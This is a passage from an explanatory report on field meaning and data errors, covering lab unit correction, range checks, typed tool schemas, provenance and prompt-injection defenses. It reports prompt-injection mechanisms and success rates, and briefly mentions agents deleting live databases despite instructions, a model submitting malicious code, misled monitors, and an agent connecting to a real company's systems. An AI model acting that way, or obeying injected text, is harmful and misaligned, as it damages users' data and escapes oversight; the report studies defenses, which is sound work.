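- The unit table shows how to get from the recorded unit to the expected one. The recorded unit may be another name for the same thing, a unit that needs conversion, a known typing error, or missing.

The program leaves a record alone if its unit is the expected one for its code. Otherwise it corrects the code first, if necessary, and then the unit. It makes a change only if the result would fall within the reasonable range for the new code and unit.

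Sometimes the unit table allows two corrections. A glucose result labeled g/dL may need converting to mg/dL, which multiplies it by 1,000, or someone may have left the "m" out of "mg/dL", in which case the number is already right. If the recorded value is 0.12, only conversion gives a result between 40 and 400, because it turns 0.12 into 120. If the recorded value is 120, conversion gives 120,000, so only restoring the "m" gives a result in that range.

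If both corrections produce a reasonable result, the program chooses the one closer to the median. This is a rough version of the Bayesian test, but it ignores how common each error is, and it favors normal results over abnormal ones. For example, some blood cancers raise kappa light chains, a protein, far above normal. The range table allows 0.1 to 5,000 mg/L for this protein and gives a median of 68.7. Suppose a record in a cancer database says 30 mg/dL, and the unit table allowed either converting it to 300 mg/L or treating the unit as a typing error for mg/L. The program would choose 30 mg/L. If the patient really had 300, the correction would remove a sign of cancer from the record.

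The share of records with the expected unit rose from 73.1% to 99.7%, and the share with any unit at all rose from 92.7% to 99.8%. The number of test types with at least 99% of records in the expected unit rose from 125 to 370, out of 428. A different name for the same unit also counted as a mismatch, so the original 73.1% doesn't mean that more than a quarter of the units were wrong.

The 99.7% figure measures agreement with the study's own range table, so it doesn't show that nearly all the records are now correct. A program that wrote the expected unit on every record would score 100%. The researchers did check whether corrected results had the same distribution as results they already trusted, and revised the tables when the distributions differed. This check should expose a common mistake, but not a rare one or one that produces ordinary-looking numbers. The study reports no comparison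 with the laboratories' original reports.

Both authors work for ConcertAI, the company whose database they corrected. They got similar results on three large datasets from the company's suppliers, but the medians in the range table came from all four datasets, so this was not a fully independent check. They have published the program with tables for 146 types of test, so other researchers could check the results independently.

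The tables can contain mistakes too. An extract in the paper gives 1 as the factor for converting g/L to mg/dL, when it should be 100. For glucose, the range check would prevent most of the harm, because a normal 1.2 g/L would become 1.2 mg/dL and the program would refuse the change.

### When the extreme value is real

The study set its limits at or near the highest and lowest 0.5% of trusted results, so up to about 1% of correct results fall outside them. For glucose, these include all correct results below 40 mg/dL or above 400 mg/dL, and many patients with such results need urgent treatment.

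Suppose a record gives a patient's glucose as 20 with no unit, and the true unit is mg/dL. The program won't fill in mg/dL, because 20 is below the range's minimum of 40. The study also suggests using the ranges to flag records for closer review or to exclude them from an analysis. If an analyst excludes them, the analysis loses both the patient with dangerously low glucose and a patient at 600 mg/dL whose record was complete and correct.

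The researchers say the method is for research, not bedside decisions, but leaving out the sickest patients can also distort research results. Bradwell and colleagues removed every converted value outside the accepted range. *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* multiplied very low potassium results by 10, assuming they had lost a decimal point, and treated results that were still implausible as missing. Very low or very high potassium can stop the heart, so a hospital that applied such a rule to live data could hide an emergency.

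A range check is safer if it only marks a value as unverified and someone then looks at it. It should also distinguish impossible values from rare ones. A program can reject a negative glucose level, but a level of 20 mg/dL is rare but possible, so someone should phone the ward about it.

### Language models as data checkers

A language model could in principle apply all these tests without hand-written rules, using general knowledge such as roughly how much people weigh and the fact that a taxi ride can't end before it starts. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models did this. They took 53 questions about real tables and added flaws to the tables, such as missing values, placeholders and contradictory fields, that would make a careless calculation wrong. They told the models to watch for these kinds of flaws.

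When it could run code, OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question about the clean tables correctly. It scored 83.3% when the tables contained extreme values, 54.7% with placeholders and other plainly bad values, and 41.1% with contradictions between fields. The models often used generic cleaning code, such as dropping every incomplete row, without finding out what was wrong with the particular table. Current models are much stronger and would presumably score higher. The order of difficulty makes sense, because finding a contradiction requires comparing two columns, while an extreme value is visible in one.

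Background knowledge helps with some data-quality tasks more than others. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) compared a language model with simple rules on online shopping data. Each score combined the share of errors a method found with the share of its alarms that were right, and a perfect score was 1. The model and the rules scored almost the same, 0.948 and 0.950, at deciding whether two listings described the same product. The model did better at finding products with the wrong brand, scoring 0.833 against 0.721 for the rules, because it had learned which companies make which products.

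Models can also write tests that other programs then run. Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues (2026), in *A generative approach for semantic auditing of electronic health records*, had language models look up published disease rates and turn them into tests of health records. In a set of intensive care records, the tests for some diagnoses found almost no patients. The diagnosis codes lacked their decimal points, so searches for the standard codes missed them. A storage-type check would not have caught this, because every code was still valid text.

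However, the method raised many alarms. In each of four patient groups, 90% to 97% of the tests failed, often because the patients differed from the general population, as people in intensive care do. The published rates that the models cited were correct in only 35% to 93% of the tests, depending on the group.

No model can detect an error that leaves no trace in its input. *SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) tested this with a simulated purchasing task in which an agent decided how much to order at a given price. Some prices were out of date or had changed unit without notice, but they looked normal. Agents on four Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to the far more expensive Fable 5, placed a significantly wrong order in about 60% of these cases, and none flagged a problem with the data. The stronger models relied on the given price just as much.

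When a clue is present, models differ in whether they use it. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents the same census figure from 2011 and asked for India's current population. Three reported the old figure as current, while the other two used the year in a neighboring field and gave the latest figure.

### Tested checks for agents

A hospital can clean its data again if it finds a mistake, but an agent may have already deleted the only copy. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on a complete plan, checks just before each action, and checks afterward. Only the first two can prevent a deletion, and there is often no complete plan to check, because the agent decides each step from what it has just read.

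Fixed rules can catch many malformed actions. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a program that checks commands before they run, for instance by confirming that the options they use exist. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of valid ones. But it doesn't check whether a valid command is a good idea, so it would probably have approved the command that emptied the personal website's database, since every option in that command existed.

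Althoubi's other experiment, which is more relevant to mistaken referents, compared ways for an agent to specify where a file edit goes. Edits by line number silently damaged 99.1% of files whose contents had since shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace either landed in the right place or failed with an error. Edits that named a function went to a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time, even in unchanged files. Agents working with databases and servers can likewise identify a target by something unique to it.

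Other checks examine how an operation changes the data. In a test from *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), a program read astronomy files that had no column names and mistook the first row of measurements for the names. It then merged the files without raising an error, but the result had 260 times as many rows as it should have. A rule that flags any table that grows more than fivefold caught the problem.

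Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, built a broader set of such checks for data-analysis agents. If an agent searches for the country "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects the search and shows the agent the actual values. It rejects a search only after checking every value in the column, because an entry missing from a sample may exist elsewhere. Across 1,054 tasks, the system gave 289 wrong answers that looked normal, compared with 405 for an existing agent. Some of the improvement came from selecting source files better. Mistakes in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but mistakes about which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Choosing the right data depends on what the question means, which is harder for a fixed rule to check.

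The most promising tested method makes the agent look for reasons it might be wrong. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) applies it whenever an agent is about to change something. The agent first states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It makes this list before looking for new evidence so that it can't pick only the doubts it expects to dismiss. Finally, it investigates each doubt using read-only actions. If it confirms one, it must draft a different action.

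The method completed 84.7% of the harder tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The best competing method, which looks for evidence that an action is right, completed 69.8%. These rates measure overall success, so they don't show how many misread fields the method caught.

When handling Ana's refund, the agent would expect to send her $45. One of its doubts would be that the order total is in cents but the refund tool takes dollars. It would look up an earlier refund, find that an order with a total of 3000 led to a refund of 30, and change the amount from 4500 to 45. But if the shop had never issued a refund, the agent could neither confirm nor dismiss the doubt, and under Oh and colleagues' rules an unresolved doubt doesn't block the action.

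That rule is reasonable for a calendar entry but not for an irreversible action. If p is the probability that the agent has misread the field, L is the loss from acting on the misreading, and C is the cost of asking a person, then asking is worthwhile when

p × L > C

A 2% chance that a weight is in pounds may be too small to justify changing the record, but it is enough reason to ask before giving a dangerous drug, assuming the person asked knows the unit.

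### Fresh readers and direct probes

An agent that has spent hours on a task may be a poor judge of its own assumptions. The method of Oh and colleagues doesn't solve this, because the same model checks the action with its whole history still in its context. A second model that hasn't seen the history could check the evidence instead. The best argument for this is that separate copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the outputs in the Mythos 5 incident to be real, while the copy involved almost never did.

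Anthropic used those copies to study the incident afterward, so this safeguard is still an untested proposal. To test it, researchers would also have to show the copies outputs from actual simulations. If the copies called those real just as often, their answers would be useless. The second model would need the raw evidence without the agent's explanations, which misled one of Anthropic's monitors. It would still need some facts about the task, such as what the customer bought, to judge whether 4500 is a sensible refund.

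A fresh reader can correct a biased interpretation of the evidence, but it can't make up for missing evidence. Besanson's purchasing task included something close to a fresh reader, a separate critic that saw the contents of the records but not their dates or sources. It caught every contradiction between two sources but missed all the duplicate supplier records with conflicting terms, all the outdated prices and all the changed units. A second check that could read the dates caught all the outdated prices. It had no rule about units, so it also missed every changed unit, which accounted for 83% of the money it could have saved.

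For that, the agent has to probe its environment. A probe is useful to the extent that its result would differ between the two readings. Before the agent emptied the website's database, it could have listed a few rows. A database meant for disposal would be very unlikely to contain real users and reviews, so if the agent had found them, it should have stopped. Checking that the address worked would not have helped, because disposable and live databases both have working addresses.

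*WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check for robots. A language model lists what an instruction takes for granted, such as that an object is safe to pick up, and which sensor reading or record would confirm each one. The robot checks these assumptions before it moves. The paper tests the system on only ten everyday cases, so it is closer to a proposal than a proven method.

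A probe that changes data can cause the harm it was supposed to prevent, so the agent should use a read-only account. Results can also be ambiguous, as they were when Anthropic's internal research model tested its internet connection. If every permitted probe would give the same result in a drill as in a real emergency, the agent has to ask someone who knows which it is.

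## Stating the meaning of a field in types and schemas

Range checks, distributions and probes are ways to infer something the producer usually knew, such as the unit of a weight. If the producer states it in a form that software can check, nobody has to infer it. Within one program, a programmer can give values types that are more specific than "number" or "text", and the compiler then rejects code that misuses a value. Between programs or organizations, a validator can check each message against a schema.

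### Unit types

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Andrew Kennedy developed a type system for units of measure. According to *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024), its most mainstream version is an extension of the programming language F#. A programmer declares the units and attaches them to numbers:

```
[<Measure>] type N         // newton
[<Measure>] type lbf       // pound-force
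[<Measure>] type s         // second

let a = 10.0<lbf> * 2.0<s>     // 20 lbf s
let b = 30.0<N> * 1.0<s>       // 30 N s
let total = a + b              // rejected: different units
```

The rules are simple algebra. Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, represents a unit as a list of exponents, so kg·m/s² has 1 for kilograms, 1 for meters and −2 for seconds. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. Adding two quantities requires identical exponents. Here, a and b are both force multiplied by time, but a has an exponent for pound-force and b has one for newtons. The programmer has to convert a before adding it:

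```
let converted = a * 4.448<N/lbf>     // 89 N s
```

F# checks that the pound-force cancels out but not that 4.448 is the right number. Allen mentions a weather model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. The compiler for Allen's own language works out conversion factors from declarations and rejects any that conflict. If a yard is declared as 3 feet and a foot as 0.3048 meters, a yard must be 0.9144 meters, so a third declaration that makes it 0.9 meters causes an error.

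Kennedy's original theory did not include unit conversion, which made it possible to prove that no program's behavior depends on how long a meter is. Allen proved how much of this result still holds when programs can convert between units. For many simple programs, a procedure can also determine whether a wrong conversion factor would change the answer. The answer would change if the program converts meters to feet, but not if it then converts the feet back to meters, because the errors cancel.

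The type of a glucose value has to include the substance as well as the unit, because mg/dL measures mass and mmol/L counts molecules, so the conversion factor depends on the substance. If the type included only the unit, the compiler would let a programmer convert glucose with the factor for creatinine.

Unit types also stop at the edge of the program. A file contains only text, so a program that reads an impulse from one needs a line like this:

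```
let impulse = float text * 1.0<N s>
```

The compiler accepts this line whatever the file contains. The programmer can't leave it out, because F# won't add a number without a unit to one in newton-seconds. But the line is still a type assumption, and writing it down helps a reviewer find it without making it more likely to be true.

### Identifier types and tagged values

The refund program that mistook order 5521 for a customer number could have used a separate type for each kind of identifier:

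```
type OrderId = OrderId of int
type CustomerId = CustomerId of int

let refund (customer: CustomerId) (amount: decimal) = ...

refund (OrderId 5521) 45.00M     // rejected: not a CustomerId
```

This wouldn't have helped the two clinics that merged their records. Both had a patient 312, and both numbers would have had the same type, patient identifier. The records needed identifiers that included the clinic as well as the patient.

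For record status, a programmer can attach a tag to each value. The freezer sensor that sent 0.0 before its first measurement could send one of three things instead:

```
type Reading =
  | Measured of float
  | Missing
  | Diagnostic of int

let respond reading =
  match reading with
  | Measured t      -> checkTemperature t
  | Missing         -> waitForReading ()
  | Diagnostic code -> callEngineer code
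```

A program can't read the temperature without first checking the tag. If the programmer forgets a case, F# gives a warning, and in some languages, such as Rust, the program won't compile. A careless programmer can still write one line that treats everything except a measurement as 0.

Tags work best when the producer has to choose one. Separate tags would have distinguished normal heart rates from unmeasured ones in the pneumonia data, but nobody can add those tags correctly years later.

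### LOINC, UCUM and FHIR

Hospitals can't share a compiler, so they rely on standards. A FHIR record can combine a LOINC code for the test with a unit from the Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM), which gives units standard spellings that programs can interpret and convert. In simplified form, the record of a glucose test looks like this:

```
{"resourceType": "Observation", "status": "final",
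 "subject": "Patient/312",
 "code": {"system": "LOINC", "code": "14749-6"},
 "valueQuantity": {"value": 20, "system": "UCUM", "code": "mmol/L"}}
```

A doctor or program that receives this record doesn't have to guess whether 20 is dangerously high or low. The LOINC code stands for glucose in serum or plasma, in moles per volume. FHIR also has a separate field for the reason a result is missing, and a record can't contain both a result and such a reason, so the two fields together work like a tagged value.

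Each standard leaves part of a field's meaning unspecified. A LOINC code for mass per volume doesn't determine whether the result is in mg/dL or g/L. UCUM doesn't identify the substance, and it accepts both "l" and "L" for liter, so a program that only compares spellings will treat the same unit as two different ones. It has a code for international units, but a program can't convert those to milligrams without knowing the drug. All three standards also accept a wrong code if it is valid.

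FHIR profiles can close some of these gaps. Rosenau and colleagues explain that one profile can build on another and make it stricter. The German hospitals had deliberately kept their shared profiles broad because their source systems varied so much. These profiles didn't specify which kind of value belonged with which laboratory code, so the national search tool needed stricter ones.

The shared profile for diagnoses allowed four coding systems, including SNOMED CT. As of March 2023, none of the 20 hospitals had used SNOMED CT for diagnoses, so a researcher who searched for a diagnosis by its SNOMED CT code would have found no patients. Still, the hospitals coded diagnoses, procedures and drugs far more uniformly than laboratory results. Rosenau and colleagues attribute this to the legal requirements for billing in Germany. Hospitals probably follow a standard more carefully when an error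 could delay a payment.

### Which rules would have stopped the investigated failures

The SEC's order on Knight Capital described two misreadings, so the four accident investigations cover five failures in all.

| Failure | Rule that would have stopped the misreading | Where it would apply | What would have escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Tagged value: measurement or diagnostic | Messages from the inertial unit to the main computer | The shutdown of both units, which left the rocket without guidance |
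| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Unit type | The thruster file, between the contractor's program and the navigators' | Pound-force seconds with the label "newton-seconds" |
| Knight Capital, 2011 | Tagged value: live or test | Data entering the trading desk's pricing system | Test data with the tag "live" |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A new named order type instead of a reused yes-or-no flag | Orders entering each of the eight servers | The old program's missing share counter |
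| UK air traffic control, 2023 | An identifier that combines a waypoint's code with its coordinates | The comparison between the two versions of the route | Any other flight plan the software couldn't process, which would still have stopped both systems |

In all five cases, the misread value came from outside the program that misread it, so a compiler that checked only that program couldn't have confirmed what the value meant. In the Mars Climate Orbiter case, the contractor's program needed unit types too. If that program's output function had accepted only newton-seconds, the compiler would have rejected the calculation in pound-force seconds, provided someone had given the thruster data the right units.

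A different tagged value might have saved Ariane 5, depending on how the programmers responded to it. If every conversion to the smaller number format had returned either a number or "too large", the compiler would have required the programmers to handle the "too large" case, even for the variables they left unprotected.

The 2011 test data shows a problem with tagging exercise data as "test". A company that wants to test its real system has to send data the system will accept. If the system rejects anything with that tag, the exercise tests little beyond the rejection. Knight would have needed a system that processed test data normally but refused to send the resulting quotes to the market.

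### What a tool schema checks

An agent's tools have schemas too. A server that uses the Model Context Protocol gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs, and it can add one for its outputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, includes a weather tool with this output field:

```
"temperature": {"type": "number",
                "description": "Temperature in celsius"}
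```

A validator checks that the temperature is a number, not that it matches the description, so 72 would pass even if the server had sent Fahrenheit. This mistake is easy to imagine because another weather tool on the same page reports 72°F in New York. In a similar example from Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, a guide for Python programmers, the schema comes from the function's return type, "int", and the words "whole degrees Celsius" appear only in the function's documentation. The schema would therefore be the same if the function returned Fahrenheit.

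Structured outputs, which many model providers offer, have the same limit. They force a model's output to match a schema, so an agent can't put a word in a numeric field. But a refund of 4500 and a refund of 45 both match the schema.

A developer can move the unit from the description into the part that the validator checks. Since its July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) has allowed tool schemas to use any keyword of JSON Schema, the language they are written in. The Model Context Protocol proposal for this change lists "oneOf", which requires a value to match exactly one of several forms. A developer could use it to write a tagged value ("Cel" is UCUM's code for degrees Celsius):

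```
"temperature": {"oneOf": [
  {"type": "object", "required": ["kind", "value", "unit"],
   "properties": {"kind":  {"const": "measured"},
                  "value": {"type": "number"},
                  "unit":  {"const": "Cel"}}},
  {"type": "object", "required": ["kind"],
   "properties": {"kind":  {"const": "missing"}}}]}
```

A validator would now reject a plain 72 or a 72 with the code for Fahrenheit, but it would accept a Fahrenheit number labeled "Cel". The protocol requires servers to follow their output schemas but only recommends that the receiving program check results against them, so some wrong results may still get through.

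For inputs, accepting more than one unit can be safer than requiring a fixed one. If Ana's shop required every refund to be labeled "dollars", an agent might well write "4500 dollars" to satisfy the schema. If the order tool returned "4500 cents" and the refund tool accepted either unit, the agent could copy both the number and the unit, and the refund tool would convert the amount.

### Descriptions and enforcement

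A type in a description affects an agent only if the model reads, understands and follows it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so even though its instructions prohibited destructive commands. A type that other software enforces works even if the model ignores it.

In a post about tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) similarly distinguishes hints from contracts. Annotations are labels, such as "read-only" and "destructive", that the program running the agent can use to decide when to ask for confirmation. The protocol's default is to treat a tool without annotations as one that may be destructive. But a server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files, so the post recommends enforcing any guarantee with access controls or isolation.

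Typed handles are one way to enforce such a rule. A handle stands for a particular resource, such as a database, and its type limits which tools can use it:

```
type TestDb = private TestDb of string
type LiveDb = private LiveDb of string

let reset (db: TestDb) = ...     // empties and rebuilds it

reset customers                  // rejected: customers is a LiveDb
```

The word "private" means that only the code that manages the databases can create these handles, so no other code can turn the live database's address into a TestDb.

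An agent that communicates in text can't hold such a value directly, so the server has to keep a table of handles. Suppose "db_7f3a" is the customer database and the table lists it as live. If the agent passes "db_7f3a" to the reset tool, the tool looks it up, finds that it is live, and returns an error. The protocol treats a handle as ordinary text, so it won't do this check automatically. Its documentation calls a handle "a name, not a capability" and advises servers to check the caller's authorization on every call.

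This check would have protected the personal website whose live database an agent passed to Prisma as if it were disposable. Whatever the agent believed, Prisma would have received a handle of the wrong type. The check might not have protected PocketOS, because its agent sent the deletion directly to the hosting company and could have bypassed a typed tool.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, try to close such routes. Their agents write short programs in Scala instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. To open a file, for example, a program needs a handle for a particular folder, and the compiler prevents it from keeping the handle after the permitted block of code ends. The design works only if every action that matters for safety requires such a handle. If the agent may start an outside program, the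 compiler can't check what that program does.

The restrictions did little harm to performance. On simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with typed programs than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to clearer return types and the compiler's error messages. On programming tasks, the one model they tested solved 41.7% with the restrictions and 43.3% without them.

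Those results don't show that the agents misread fewer fields. The airline's function for canceling a reservation takes the reservation number as plain text, and the one for finding flights takes the origin, destination and date as three pieces of text. So the compiler would accept a program that swapped the origin and destination, or canceled someone else's reservation. Odersky and colleagues say they aim to prevent only unsafe operations, not wrong results.

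### Experiments with stricter tool inputs

In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) tested whether a list of permitted values would stop a model from inventing identifiers. While developing a system for factories, Chethan had asked an agent about faults at a bonding station. The agent searched for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4. The search found nothing, and the agent reported excellent quality at the station with the most faults on the line that week.

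In the experiment, the model Qwen3-32B answered 72 questions about six simulated industrial sites. When the tools accepted any text, it invented identifiers in 43% of cases. When the tools' schemas listed the valid identifiers, it invented none and got all 72 results right. The second version also described how each identifier related to the rest of the site, but Chethan expects the list alone would have prevented most of the errors.

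Such lists probably help agents a lot when the valid values are few and known. Chethan's sites had between 6 and 14 stations each. However, S4 was the bonding station at the aerospace site and a tablet press at the pharmaceutical one, so a validator with the wrong site's list would still accept S4.

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a more general check, which rejects any call that doesn't name a registered tool or whose arguments don't match the declared types. The check needs no access to the model, but it is only as strict as those types. If the type for a station is "text", for example, the check accepts "BOND-1".

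Choosing the right entity from several valid ones is much harder. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave five models 60 office tasks, such as e-mailing Alex about a product launch when the company employed more than one Alex. With four ordinary methods, the models always chose the right tool but acted on the wrong person, document or event in 24% to 26% of runs. These methods required the agent to act, even when the request was truly ambiguous.

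Two stricter methods let the agent ask or decline. One required the best candidate to have a high enough score and a clear lead over the next. The other required a resolved entity of the right type and a record of the evidence for choosing it. Neither produced any wrong-entity actions, but both completed far fewer tasks:

| Method | Task completed | Acted on wrong entity |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% |
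| Require a clear best candidate | 31.7% | 0% |
| Require a typed entity and evidence | 26.0% | 0% |

The drop from 74.0% to 31.7% means that requiring a clear best candidate also prevented many correct actions. Only 8.3% of runs involved a request that the agent could not resolve by itself. In practice, the person might answer the agent's question and the task would continue, so the main drawback could be extra questions. It is also unclear how reliably the methods could be enforced. Suresh Babu and Indukuri implemented the requirement for a clear best candidate with structured prompts, so its 0% depended on the models following instructions.

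A stricter format can also replace visible errors with less visible ones. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, described the same tools to a model in prose and in schemas containing the same information. With schemas, the average number of invalid calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72, but the number of valid calls that didn't help with the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Part of that rise is expected, since only valid calls could be counted as unhelpful. The model had only half a billion parameters and completed no tasks under any condition, so the result is weak evidence about the models people use now.

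### When the declared type is false

Wrong declarations are common. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 Model Context Protocol servers and found wrong parameter meanings in 3,449 (about 32%) and missing descriptions of what a tool returns in 3,093. An accurate description can also become false when a developer changes the tool, which Liu and colleagues found to be common.

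A false declaration can be worse than none. An agent that sees 4500 without a unit might look up an earlier refund, but it has less reason to do so if the field is labeled "dollars". The navigators of the Mars Climate Orbiter relied on a clear, official specification that was wrong about the file they received.

Developers can reduce this risk by generating the label from the code that produces the value. If a program calculates an impulse with unit types and writes the resulting unit to the file, the label always matches the unit used in the calculation. A person can still enter the original data in the wrong unit, so the consumer should keep comparing labeled values with trusted ones.

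### The work of writing types

Types take time to write, though the amounts in recent studies are modest. Odersky and colleagues wrote about 1,000 lines of reusable Scala code, plus a few hundred each for the airline and the shop. Chethan needed four to eight hours per industry once the information was available, and one to three days to gather it. A factory with thousands of machines would take much longer. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (2026) describes typed tools for laboratories. The tools' developers interview each researcher to find out how the analysis should work, and they would need to do so however quickly they could write the code.

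Some tools infer units from existing code. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* describes one for C++, Phriky Units, that requires no annotations. Its designers gave up the guarantee of catching every error to keep the tool simple and fast.

Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents could help write typed interfaces from existing tool schemas, with people reviewing them before use. This would save time where the schema or code contains the field's meaning. But the schema for Ana's refund tool doesn't include a unit, so a model would have to guess one. If the reviewer missed it, every later agent would treat the guess as an official declaration.

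### Tasks that no schema anticipates

A developer can list a factory's stations but not everything an agent might encounter while fixing a server or searching the web. Nobody would have declared a type for the real company that Claude Opus 4.7 mistook for a participant in its exercise. Schemas also leave out much of what an agent needs to know about familiar tools. *Contract2Tool* (2026) points out that schemas mainly describe how to call a tool and don't fully specify when to use it or how risky it is.

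Developers don't need to anticipate everything if they restrict the actions that could do serious harm. An agent could read anything on a server but need a typed handle to delete a database, send money or publish software. Any of these actions without a handle would need a person's approval. Even if Opus 4.7 had still treated the real company as part of the exercise, a network handle that listed only the exercise's machines would have blocked the connection.

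This is harder when the task requires broad access. In AISI's tests, a handle that allowed downloads but not submissions would probably have stopped Mythos 5 from submitting malicious code to a public project. It would also have prevented an agent from doing its job if that job was to contribute to such projects, so whoever assigned the job would have to decide which projects the agent could change.

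## Tracking where a value or an instruction came from

When a declared unit or status turns out to be false, someone has to find out who declared it and what else depends on it. A provenance record makes this possible by listing where and when a value originated, what each program did to it on the way, and who was responsible.

A widely used standard for such records is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes its three main components. Entities are pieces of data. Activities are processes that use some entities and produce others. Agents are the people, organizations or programs responsible for the activities, so an agent in PROV need not be an AI. Links between the components record, for example, that an activity used one value to produce another. Each activity can also have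 a start and end time.

### One value in three systems

Suppose a laboratory measures a patient's glucose at 20 mmol/L. The hospital's record system imports the result, and a regional diabetes registry copies it from the hospital overnight. On May 3, the hospital installed a new version of its import program, which changes the unit to mg/dL without converting the number.

| Value | Source | Activity | Time | Responsible |
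|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mmol/L | Blood sample | Glucose test | May 4, 7:10 | Laboratory |
| 20 mg/dL | Laboratory's result | Import program, version 7 | May 4, 7:15 | Hospital |
| "Severe low" | Hospital's result | Nightly classification | May 5, 2:00 | Registry |

The registry now lists a severe low for a patient whose glucose was dangerously high. The entry looks valid because 20 mg/dL is a possible level. A few weeks later, an analyst notices that this hospital has far more severe lows than it used to. The analyst picks one and follows the links back from the registry's entry to the hospital's 20 mg/dL, and then to the laboratory's 20 mmol/L. The import program caused the error by changing the unit without converting the number.

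The hospital can also follow the links forward to list every value that version 7 produced, recalculate each one from the laboratory's original, and send the corrections to the registry. The registry then reclassifies only the entries that depended on those values. A patient elsewhere whose level really was 20 mg/dL keeps the correct entry, whereas a rule that deleted every suspiciously low value would have removed it.

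This works only if the hospital kept the original results and the version numbers. If a program corrects units by overwriting the original values, they are lost. If a nurse has already given the patient sugar, the record can't undo that, but it does identify the patients whom someone should check. The analyst discovered the error by comparing distributions, not from the record.

### Text from the wrong speaker

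The origin of a piece of text also determines whether an AI agent should obey it. The agent receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and the contents of web pages as one stream of tokens. Special markers divide the stream into roles, such as system (the developer), user and tool output. The agent should treat text from a tool as information, not as instructions. In a prompt injection, someone places an instruction in a web page, an email or a file, and the agent obeys it as though its user had written it. The assistant that sent a contract because a supplier asked for it by email made the same mistake without any attacker.

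Databases once had a similar problem. A program would paste a visitor's text into a database command, and the database would run part of that text as code. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the visitor's text, so that the database could only treat the text as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the solution didn't come from getting better at recognizing malicious text. Fixing the structure first was possible because database commands have a formal grammar. Ordinary language has no formal grammar that separates an instruction from a quotation of one.

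To study how models tell roles apart, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, put identical passages of web text between the markers for each role. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize the role from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probe to real conversations in four open-weight models. When they marked users' messages as tool output, the probe still assigned an average probability of 76% to 88% to the user role. The probability it assigned to tool output never exceeded 20%.

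These models evidently represent text that sounds like a user much as they represent text marked as the user's, and when the two conflict, they rely more on how the text sounds than on the marker. This is like a program that guesses the unit of a glucose reading from the number when the correct unit is in the next column.

The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 simulated attacks on an agent summarizing web pages, the researchers kept the harmful request the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the request least like a user's message and 70% when it rated it most like one. This correlation doesn't prove that confusion about the speaker caused the failures, because some wordings may be more persuasive than others. Another experiment gives better evidence. The researchers inserted arguments written in the style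 of the model's own reasoning, then reworded them to remove the style but keep the argument. The success rate dropped from 61% to 10%.

The researchers probed four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. These are less capable than the best current models, which may track roles better.

### Training models to rank their sources

One type of defense trains the model to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, and a user's over anything in a tool result. This suits almost any task, because the agent can still read everything and decide what to do.

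It reduces successful attacks but doesn't eliminate them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a public test in which all 13 leading models complied with some of 272,000 attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, now several versions old. Attackers who could adapt to the model's responses succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the model must have resisted some kinds of attack consistently. But an attacker who could send a hundred emails would still have had a good chance of success.

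Ye and colleagues think that current models resist attacks mainly by recognizing familiar ones, not by identifying who is speaking. If so, a model trained to treat requests to upload a private file as suspicious will do the same when the request comes from its own user.

### How FIDES labels data and blocks an action

The other family leaves the model unchanged and puts the protection in ordinary software around it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes these defenses as tracking where information originates, how it spreads and whether it may influence a sensitive action. FIDES, a Microsoft system, is a good example because its rules are simple. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

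FIDES labels every message and tool result with its integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). By default, the developer's and user's messages are trusted. Emails and web pages that an outsider could have written are untrusted. Confidentiality can be a list of the people allowed to read the data.

When a program or model produces z from x and y, FIDES combines their labels:

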